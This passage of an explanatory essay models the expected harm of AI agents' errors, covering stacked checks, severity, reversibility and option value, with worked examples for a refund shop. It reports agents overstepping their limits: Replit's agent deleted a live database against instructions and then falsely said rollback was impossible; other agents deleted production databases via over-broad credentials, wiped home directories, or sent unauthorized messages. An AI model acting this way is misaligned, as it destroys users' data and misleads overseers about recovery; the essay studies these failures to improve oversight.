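For the two checks in the test, this is 0.110 × 0.948 = 0.104. Measuring the 0.948 requires testing both checks on the same errors.

The difference between 100 and 110 is small because the testers caught so few commands of either kind. With better checks, multiplying their separate miss rates can greatly underestimate how many errors get through. Suppose a company has three checks that each miss 10% of errors when tested alone. If they were independent, 0.1% of errors would get past all three. But if the second and third checks each miss 60% of the errors that reach them, 3.6% get past all three (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), which is 36 times as many.

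Even unrelated checks can miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the shop's wrong refunds are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two checks misses 2% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Each check then misses 21% overall, and multiplying the two rates suggests that 4.4% of errors will get past both. In fact 8.0% will, and nearly all of those will be subtle errors.

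Checks may also rely on the same information. If the shop's software and the clerk both compare each refund with the price in the order record, both checks will fail when that price is wrong. A clerk who looks at the customer's bank receipt instead may catch fewer errors overall but more of the ones that the software misses.

The total of 110 also depends on people behaving the same way when another check is running. Anthropic combined the decisions of testers and auto mode after the fact, and the testers weren't relying on auto mode to screen requests first. In a live system, a person who sees only a few requests a day might read them closely, or might assume they are safe. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of the second effect. Their participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers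 are small, but if seeing failures keeps people alert, an automated check that removes most failures may make the people who review what remains less alert.

Requests for confirmation have the same weakness. When a model stops to ask the user, as OpenAI's models do under its confirmation policy, the request can lower q only if the user is willing to say no. How the system asks may matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, although many of the rejected plans may have been unwelcome rather than dangerous.

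Adding a stage can raise q if the system blocks an action only when both stages object. The March version of auto mode worked this way. A quick first stage flagged suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsidered them. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the real cases of overstepping and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. With the second stage added, the miss rate rose to 17% and the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%.

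Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much they cost. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. On average, the first stage alone would let through 0.7 dangerous actions and block about 850 harmless ones, while the two stages together would let through 1.7 and block about 40. Adding the second stage therefore lets through one more dangerous action but avoids about 810 interruptions. If each interruption costs $1 of someone's time, the second stage saves money when a dangerous action costs less than about $800. For an agent that can delete a live database, the first stage alone would be cheaper.

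A company can measure its combined q by planting known errors. The shop could add 200 wrong refunds to the agent's queue over several months, with the same mix of easy and subtle cases as its real errors, and block the payments at the last step. If 20 get past both the software and the clerk, q is about 10%, with a plausible range of 7% to 15%. The shop should have both the software and the clerk review all 200, including those the other has already stopped, so it can see which errors both miss.

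## How much damage a failure does

The shop can plant errors to learn how many get past its checks, but it also has to know how much damage each one does if nobody undoes it. That damage, the severity S, depends on what the system can access, how much one action can change, what is at stake in the setting and how many people the action affects.

### What a mistake can reach

Suppose the shop's agent also clears out old files, and in one deletion out of 1,000 it deletes the wrong folder. If the folder holds temporary images, the loss might be $10. If it is on a drive that five people share, each might lose a day's work, for a total of $1,000. If it is on the production system, which runs the live shop, sales might stop for two days at a cost of $40,000. The error rate is the same in all three cases, but if nothing stops or reverses the error, the expected loss per deletion is 1 cent for the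 temporary images, $1 for the shared drive and $40 for the production system.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a real case in which coding agents did no lasting damage but could have done serious damage. Three developers had turned off the approval step in their agents, and their work environments held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, a command that deletes a database table, on production systems. The developers had just created both tables as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything. But the setup had no control that treated critical tables differently from temporary ones. The researchers work for a security company and have kept the records confidential, so outsiders can't check the account.

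Engineers call the reach of a mistake its blast radius, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as everything the mistake can affect before the agent needs a new authorization. Credentials, file permissions and network connections determine the radius, so a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't shrink it. For example, telling an agent to stay away from the production database may lower p in the formula, but S stays the same as long as the agent still has access.

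In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in a staging environment, a version of a system for testing changes, when it had a problem with its credentials. It then used an access token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions at PocketOS's cloud provider, as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the agent acknowledged guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers. The provider later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's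 entire database*.

Public complaints about coding agents often involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because the command line treats "~" as that directory. The 42% probably overstates the share among all mistakes, since few people write a public post about one damaged project file.

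Cutting an agent's access reduces the damage a failure can do (S) but can make failures more likely (p). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company's account of a year of agent deployments, in which agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information. One remedy is to give an agent broad read access but require separate permission for deletions and other risky changes. Companies may also give more capable models more access, so S can grow while p falls.

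Some actions do little damage themselves but allow later ones to do more. For example, an agent that shares a shop's password may cost the shop nothing that day. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for agents' actions based on whether the action is reversible, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives another party lasting access.

The damage also depends on when a failure happens and how much relies on the thing that failed. An agent reportedly erased a television show's finished edit weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The same deletion a year after release, when many copies existed, would have done much less damage. A wrong price in a shop's price list does more damage than one on a single customer's invoice, because it affects everyone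 who orders before someone corrects it.

### Why the average can mislead

Because reach varies so much, most failures may be cheap while a few are ruinous. Suppose 1,000 errors take effect, of which 999 cost $100 each and one costs $1,000,000. The mean loss is

(999 × $100 + $1,000,000) / 1,000 = $1,099.90

A typical error costs $100, which is the median (middle) loss, but a budget of $100 per error would cover only an eleventh of the total loss.

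The mean is also hard to learn from experience. If each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the large one, a record of 100 errors has a 90% chance of containing no large loss (0.999^100), and its average is then $100. If the record includes one large loss, the average is $10,099, about nine times the true mean. No record of 100 errors gives an average close to the true one. At five errors a month, the shop would wait an average of almost 17 years for a large loss.

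Incident records are similarly skewed toward low severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. Minor failures seldom reach a public database, so the true distribution is probably even more skewed.

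### Scenarios instead of a single product

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, which reduces risk to a mean, is misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a complete list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage.

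For the file-clearing agent, suppose that at most one wrong deletion takes effect in a year. With invented probabilities, the list might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a scratch folder | 30% | $10 | 35.5% |
| Deletes a folder on the shared drive | 5% | $1,000 | 5.5% |
| Deletes a production folder | 0.5% | $40,000 | 0.5% |

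The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom up. Plotting it against the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The expected loss is $253 a year, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the production folder. The owner can use the list to see which folder to protect.

Kaplan and Garrick thought a single curve was not enough, because the probabilities are themselves uncertain. The shop has no record of production deletions, so its 0.5% is a guess. It might be 50% confident that such a deletion would happen no more than once in 200 years, and 90% confident that it would happen no more than once in 40. Drawing one curve for each level of confidence gives a family of curves that shows this uncertainty.

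Nobody can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for everything the analyst hasn't thought of and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That is reasonable for frequency, but the category also needs a damage estimate, and a clean record gives no information about how bad an unimagined failure would be. Garrick later called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

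### Summaries for a decision

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to show a decision-maker the curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one was worth its extra cost. That works for a choice between two reactors, but a company with fifty agents can't compare fifty families of curves every time it sets a budget. It needs a summary of each risk. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst can reduce a curve to one number, for example by giving extra weight to large losses and then taking the average, but they warned that this discards a great deal of information. The choice of summary can also change how the risks rank.

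The table shows several summaries of the 1,000 losses from the earlier example, with and without a control that limits any single loss to $10,000.

| Summary | No limit | $10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $100 | $100 |
| Mean | $1,099.90 | $109.90 |
| 99th percentile | $100 | $100 |
| Average of the worst 1% | $100,090 | $1,090 |
| Largest loss | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The mean is the right basis for a budget if the company can survive the large loss. A small shop that would go bankrupt should also look at a tail measure, which describes only the worst outcomes. The 99th percentile is $100 in both columns because it misses the disaster, which is rarer than 1 in 100. The average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which financial risk managers call expected shortfall, includes the disaster, but estimating it takes even more data than estimating the mean.

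Limiting the worst-case damage doesn't require estimating any probabilities. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested limits for agents, from isolating the program and its files to restricting its network access, request rate and budget. These limits also cover failures that nobody listed, so they partly make up for an incomplete list. They have to apply to the total as well as to each action, because an agent that can issue $10,000 refunds can lose $1,000,000 in 100 refunds. Tighter limits also prevent the agent from doing some useful work.

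To choose a cap, the shop has to decide which worst case it means. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, distinguish the worst outcome that is physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst that is plausible. Planning for the worst possible outcome can make almost any system look unacceptable, but planning for the worst plausible one requires a judgement about how likely an outcome must be to count. PocketOS may not have thought it plausible that a staging task would wipe out a production database.

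### What 272 experts expected

There is almost no record of losses for the largest possible harms from AI, so researchers ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds and covered 24 risks, from privacy loss to weapons development. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

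For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The researchers defined the levels for ten types of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
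| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

An expert who was sure that a risk would do substantial harm could put all 100 points on level 3, while one who was unsure could spread them out. Most did spread them, with considerable weight on both the middle levels and the top. The experts did this twice, once assuming that organizations and governments continue their existing practices and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under existing practices:

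| Risk | Mean level | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under existing practices. With pragmatic efforts, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

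The mean level is the least informative of these numbers. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm has a mean of 3, and so does one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second costs at least $50 billion on average. The catastrophe column is therefore more useful for calculating expected loss, but the experts also disagreed most about it.

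Those percentages are opinions, and they may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, for example 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. The survey percentages also can't be combined into an overall probability. Treating the 18 risks as independent would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes, but the risks overlap and respondents weren't asked for a joint probability.

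Expert ratings like these can help a government decide which risks to study first, and the spread of points shows how unsure the experts are. They can't supply S for an agent, because the experts estimated the total harm from a category of AI use over five years. Their estimates already include how often systems fail and how many failures people stop, so multiplying them by N, p and q would count those factors twice.

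### Different harms on one scale

Anyone who uses the five levels also accepts comparisons between types of harm. Level 3 starts at one death or $1 million and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate one death with $1 million. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death, so a death in a catastrophe counts for a tenth as much. The researchers originally set the financial threshold for level 5 at $10 billion. After a pilot test, they raised it because some existing risks already cost more than that in a year, but the change left a $50 billion loss without a level.

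Privacy harms are even harder to place on the scale. A breach of two million people's data is rated severe, while an accident that kills 50 people is rated only substantial, an order many people would reverse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. When a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level. This avoids having to add deaths to dollars, but it gives a risk that is severe in one way the same rating as one that is severe in five.

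*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels of harm by number of deaths and translates each into equivalent amounts of money, lost jobs and other damage. Because these equivalences are explicit, readers who disagree with them can change them. But level 1 starts at temporary disruption of an industry, so every mistake the refund shop could make would fall below it.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident separately for each of ten types of harm, which avoids having to convert one type into another. One 2018 incident involving airplane passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for malicious content. Separate ratings preserve more information than a single rating, but anyone who wants to rank types of harm still has to combine the numbers.

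Giudici and colleagues ranked types of harm without treating the severity ratings as quantities. They calculated how unevenly incidents were distributed across the severity levels for each type. Environmental harm ranked first because nearly all the incidents did negligible environmental damage. It scored 0.461 on their main index, which would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, yet they also suggest using the index to help set priorities. A regulator who relied on the ranking alone would prioritize environmental harm, even though these incidents hardly ever caused it.

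Kaplan and Garrick measured each type of damage separately and gave the probability of each combination, such as more than 10 deaths together with more than $1 million in property damage. If one design is safer on every type of damage, people can choose it without weighing one type against another. But if one design protects customers' data better and the other protects their money better, whoever chooses has to decide how much loss of data is as bad as a given loss of money.

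## Whether the damage can be undone

If someone undoes an error in time, the shop bears only the repair cost, C, instead of the full severity, S. The formula treats reversibility, u, as the probability that this happens, rather than classing each action as reversible or irreversible, because a shop may be able to recall a wrong payment on Monday but not on Friday. It includes C because even Monday's recall takes work.

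### What undoing requires

To undo an error, the shop needs a way back, such as a bank that will recall the payment. Someone also has to notice the error, and has to do so before the harm is complete, for example before the customer spends the money and closes the account. Suppose a way back exists for 95% of wrong refunds, staff notice 90% of those in time, and 94% of their attempts then succeed:

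u = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.94 ≈ 0.80

Each step works at least nine times in ten, but a fifth of the errors still cost the full $200.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter standard for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. They use this standard to sort agents' tools into five classes.

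| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the system | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
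| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act autonomously |

Of the 536 classified tools, 333 change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 are in the irreversible class. That share is far larger than the 0.8% of agent actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample, but it is a share of tools rather than actions. Each tool counts once, however rarely agents use it, and its default class reflects the broadest effect it can have.

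The classes also depend on judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. After the review, 75 ratings matched the original list and 67 were higher, often because of different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

### The average loss per error

The bracket in the expected-harm formula, which gives the average loss from an error that takes effect, can be rearranged:

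average loss = (1 − u) × S + u × C = S − u × (S − C)

In the second version, each undone error saves S − C. For the shop's refunds this is $195, so raising u by 10 percentage points saves an average of $19.50 per error. If the repair costs more than the error, as when a clerk spends $5 of working time to recover $3, the shop should leave the error alone.

C also includes any harm done before the repair. PocketOS got its deleted database back, but its customers had already been through a 30-hour outage.

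Late detection lowers u even when the process for reversing errors stays the same. Suppose the bank recalls 80% of wrong refunds if the shop asks within seven days, and none after that. Errors happen at random times, and the shop finds them when it checks its accounts.

| Shop checks its accounts | Errors found within seven days | u | Average loss per error | Loss from five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
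| Every 7 days | 100% | 0.8 | $44 | $220 |
| Every 14 days | 50% | 0.4 | $122 | $610 |
| Every 28 days | 25% | 0.2 | $161 | $805 |

Moving from monthly to weekly checks saves $585 without any change to the model. Daily checks would save nothing more here, because weekly checks already find every error before the deadline.

### A file, a database, an email and a secret

Version control software keeps earlier versions of a file, so a developer can usually reverse an agent's edit with one command. Reversing it is harder if someone else has changed the file since. Waghmare and Sufi tested a case in which a colleague edited a different paragraph after the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A merge that compared the saved copy with both sets of changes removed only the mistake.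 When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

Some commands bypass version control or damage its records. OpenAI warned in its safety notes on GPT-5.3-Codex that simple instructions like "clean the folder" can involve commands that lose data. A version history helps most when the agent can't delete it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude was renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access, and The Decoder reported that two developers had complained of irreversible losses.

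Recovering a deleted database depends on the backup. If the last backup ran at midnight and an agent deletes the database at noon, restoring it loses twelve hours of orders. Even a perfect restoration can do damage, as Waghmare and Sufi found with a small test database. An agent created a table, and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to exactly its original state, but it also erased the other user's row.

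Nobody can make a recipient forget an email, and Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message. But many wrong emails do little harm. If an agent sends a customer the wrong appointment time, it can send a correction before the appointment. After sending a customer another person's medical records, though, it can only ask the customer not to share them. So the same tool can have a u near 1 for one message and near 0 for another.

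A leaked secret can't become secret again either, but the owner can sometimes make it worthless. A company can replace a leaked password, which works if nobody has used the old one yet. Suppose thieves use half of all leaked passwords within four hours, and half of the remaining ones in every four hours after that. Misuse costs $10,000, and replacing a password in time costs $100. A company that replaces the password after one hour is in time in 84% of cases, so its average loss is about $1,700. The average is $5,050 after four hours and about $9,800 after a day. A medical history can't be replaced, so its owner can't repair the leak this way, even by noticing it early.

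### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, despite instructions not to change anything. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had ruled out a rollback on the grounds that it had destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked. Documentation quoted by The Stack also describes rollbacks as covering database changes.

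The agent's false statement still shaped some reports of the case. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* said Lemkin could not roll back, although it also reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the company had backups. An AI-generated note in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss. Lemkin's account is better evidence because he had tried the rollback.

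Anyone who believed the agent would have set u to zero even though the data could be recovered, and might have spent days rebuilding it by hand. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if an agent wrongly reports that a backup exists, its owner may approve an irreversible deletion.

A company can test whether a backup works by occasionally restoring it to a spare machine. Past successes don't guarantee that the next restoration will work, but they are much better evidence than an agent's answer. After the incident, Replit separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation makes it harder for an agent to reach live data, while the better rollback raises u.

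### When every error is reversible

Errors can be expensive even if u is 1. Suppose an agent files 200,000 documents a month and puts 2% of them in the wrong folder. Staff find and move all 4,000, which takes 15 minutes each at $40 an hour, so C is $10. The total is

200,000 × 0.02 × $10 = $40,000 a month

That is twice the harm from an agent that makes one irreversible $20,000 mistake every month. The repairs take 1,000 hours a month, or the full working time of about six people. If the company has staff for only 3,000 repairs a month, the backlog grows by 1,000 each month, and some errors will cause damage before anyone repairs them.

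Repairs are much cheaper when many errors have the same cause. If a single faulty rule misplaced 4,000 documents, a programmer might move them back with one script in an afternoon, and an estimate of $10 per document would be too high. If the errors have nothing in common, staff have to find and understand each one.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes standard procedures for reversing agents' actions, and predicts that reviewing rollback requests will take a lot of human or AI labor. It also warns that users may watch their agents less closely if another company has to undo the mistakes. If the refund shop raises u from 0.8 to 0.9 but the clerk becomes less careful and q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the monthly total is still about $220.

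### OpenAI's Operator test

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser to do such things as order groceries and manage email. Before adding safeguards, the company gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

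- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the model removed labels from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

The test gives an error rate of 13% per task and a rough estimate of 8/13, or 62%, for u. Because there were so few errors, the true u could be from about 32% to 86%. If 5% of tasks led to an error of the more serious kind, 10,000 tasks would lead to 500 such errors, with a plausible range of about 160 to 1,130.

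The five errors also differ in how harmful and how reversible they are. A wrong meal can't be returned but costs little. The reminder's date takes seconds to correct, and would do harm only if the user relied on it before noticing the mistake. The removed labels can be restored if the user has a record of which emails had them. OpenAI's count is therefore more informative about u than about S.

OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before finalizing actions such as purchases and emails. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The company estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Confirmations reduce q but don't change u.

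OpenAI gave no calculation for the 90%. If every error counts equally, users would have to reject about 98% of the wrong actions they were asked about, since 0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90. Anthropic's testers, who were tired of harmless requests by the end, refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate Operator's confirmations would stop about 13% of errors. A user who has just asked for a particular pair of shoes is more likely to notice the wrong pair, so the true figure for Operator was probably well above 13%, though it may have been well below 90%.

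### Later tests of OpenAI's agents

How often OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation has changed little since then. After giving Operator a new model in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the test and found that Operator asked in 94% of the necessary cases, including every financial transaction. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 91.0% for Operator's successor and restated the two Operator results as 90.8% and 92.1%. These changes are almost as large as the differences between the models. OpenAI considered the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the failures in the test weren't real.

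OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced a new version of the test, so these scores aren't comparable with Operator's. The later scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A perfect score is 1.00.

| Type of action | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
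| High-stakes communication | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| General confirmation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The models do best on payments and important messages, where a missed confirmation would tend to do the most harm. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported the misbehavior that remained under the confirmation policy. In its simulated workplaces, this included improper sharing of data and, in 1.4% of cases, unauthorized messages to outsiders. Backups can't reverse a disclosure, although they can reverse many destructive actions.

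OpenAI also tests whether coding agents can undo their own work. At the end of a long session, the agent has to reverse all of its own changes and leave the user's alone. In these deliberately difficult cases, GPT-5.3-Codex reversed its work perfectly 1% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 18% and GPT-5.5 52%. GPT-5.5 kept the user's work intact in 57% of cases, so a company that relied on it to undo its changes would still lose some of its users' work in sessions like these.

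GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a related test, in which OpenAI placed user edits where the agent might overwrite them. Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything in 44% of cases.

### Undo systems for agents

Researchers have proposed several ways to give agents an undo function. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context (the text and information it works from) and its effects on the outside world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but how much of the outside world it can restore depends on what the agent did. It can't recover the time and computing already used.

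*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses this distinction to help stuck agents. When its approach has stopped working, an agent can call a rollback tool and return to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. Without that lesson, it might repeat the mistake.

*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves the current state before any destructive action, so that a user can restore it if the action proves harmful. This works for files and other data that the system controls. The system can't guarantee that it can undo a sent email, a published message or a request to another company's service, so *Parallax* calls for human approval of irreversible actions outside the system.

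Some actions need a second action to offset them, such as a cancellation after a booking. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use offsetting actions. SagaLLM prepares them when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS divides the work into limited transactions, keeps a list of the actions taken, and has a separate agent reverse them when a transaction would leave things worse. *POLAR* objects that a reviewer can check the rollback only after it has run. Before allowing an action, its own method looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, although the tested version did not simulate the full state that the action would produce.

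Undoing an action also requires that an offsetting action exist. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a rollback function that restores a saved checkpoint and reverses completed actions, but only where the connected services allow it. None of these systems can undo physical harm. If a robot injures someone, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points to prevention or compensation instead.

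Staged execution avoids part of the problem by delaying a change until someone has checked it. An email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes, and a database can keep a group of changes provisional until a final command makes them permanent. The changes are easy to cancel during that time. This lowers q in the formula, because a wrong action that is cancelled never takes effect. But the tool has to support the delay. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that made each change permanent before it returned a result, so a later rollback command had nothing left to cancel.

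Asking users to approve only the actions that are hard to undo may not reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs to see how often different rules would have paused the agent. Their reversibility rule, which also treated web visits as a possible route for leaks, would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asked before every change. In other runs, the reversibility rule caught all 29 of the attack actions they could trace, while the simple rule caught 18. The reversibility rule caught the other 11 because of how it treated web visits.

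### The value of keeping a choice open

An irreversible action can be harmful even if it looks right at the time, because it prevents people from using what they learn later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), with the example of developing a natural area that nobody could restore. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. If people will learn more about the costs and benefits, keeping the choice open has value even for someone who doesn't dislike risk. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value.

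Suppose the shop can have its agent permanently delete old sales records. Deleting them saves $500 in storage this year and $500 next year. There is a 25% chance that a tax audit next year will require the records, and not having them would cost $3,000. The shop will learn whether there is an audit before it has to pay for next year's storage.

- If the shop deletes the records now, it saves $1,000 and has an expected loss of 0.25 × $3,000 = $750, for a net gain of $250.
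- If it keeps them for both years, it saves nothing and loses nothing, for a net gain of $0.
- If it keeps them this year and then decides, it saves $500 next year in the 75% of cases without an audit, for an expected gain of $375.

Waiting is $125 better than deleting the records now, because the shop can still delete them next year if it turns out not to need them. An analyst who compares only the first two plans would delete them now. Without the news about the audit, the best the shop could do after waiting would be to keep the records, for a gain of $0, so the option value is $375.

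If an audit is unlikely enough, the shop should delete the records now rather than wait. If x is the chance of an audit, deleting now is worth $1,000 − $3,000x and waiting is worth $500 × (1 − x). The two are equal at x = 20%, so deleting now is better below that. If the shop won't learn anything about the audit in time, it should delete now whenever x is below a third.

An undo function gives the shop a better option. If it can move the records to an archive for $100 and restore them at no further cost, it saves $400 this year and still expects to save $375 next year. The total of $775 is more than it would save under any of the other plans. However, an agent could leak the archived records.

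## Why the same error rate does more harm in action than in advice

When a company lets an AI system act instead of advise, several factors in the formula usually change together, and their effects multiply. Suppose a wholesaler uses a model to process suppliers' invoices. At first the model recommends each payment and a clerk decides whether to make it. Later the model makes the payments itself. It gets 2% of payments wrong in both cases.

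The numbers in this comparison are invented. Exposure rises from 1,000 payments a month to 10,000. A simple software check replaces the clerk and catches only one error in ten, while the clerk caught eight. The model also starts paying larger invoices, so severity rises from $500 to $1,000. Staff notice errors later, so reversibility drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Undoing an error costs $20 in both cases.

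| Step | Advisory use | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Payments proposed (N) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong payments (N × p) | 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 | 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 |
| Wrong payments that take effect (N × p × q) | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 200 × 0.9 = 180 |
| Unrecovered loss per effective error, (1 − u) × S | 0.1 × $500 = $50 | 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 |
| Repair cost per effective error, u × C | 0.9 × $20 = $18 | 0.6 × $20 = $12 |
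| Average loss per effective error | $68 | $412 |
| Expected harm per month | 4 × $68 = $272 | 180 × $412 = $74,160 |

Expected harm is 273 times higher in autonomous use than in advice, although an accuracy test would give both the same score. Stein measured a shift toward action tools, so more developers may be moving from advice to autonomous use.

### Dividing the increase among the factors

The increase is the product of three ratios, for exposure, pass-through and the average loss per effective error:

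10 × 4.5 × 6.06 ≈ 273

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor gets a share of the total:

ln 10 + ln 4.5 + ln 6.06 = 2.303 + 1.504 + 1.802 = 5.609
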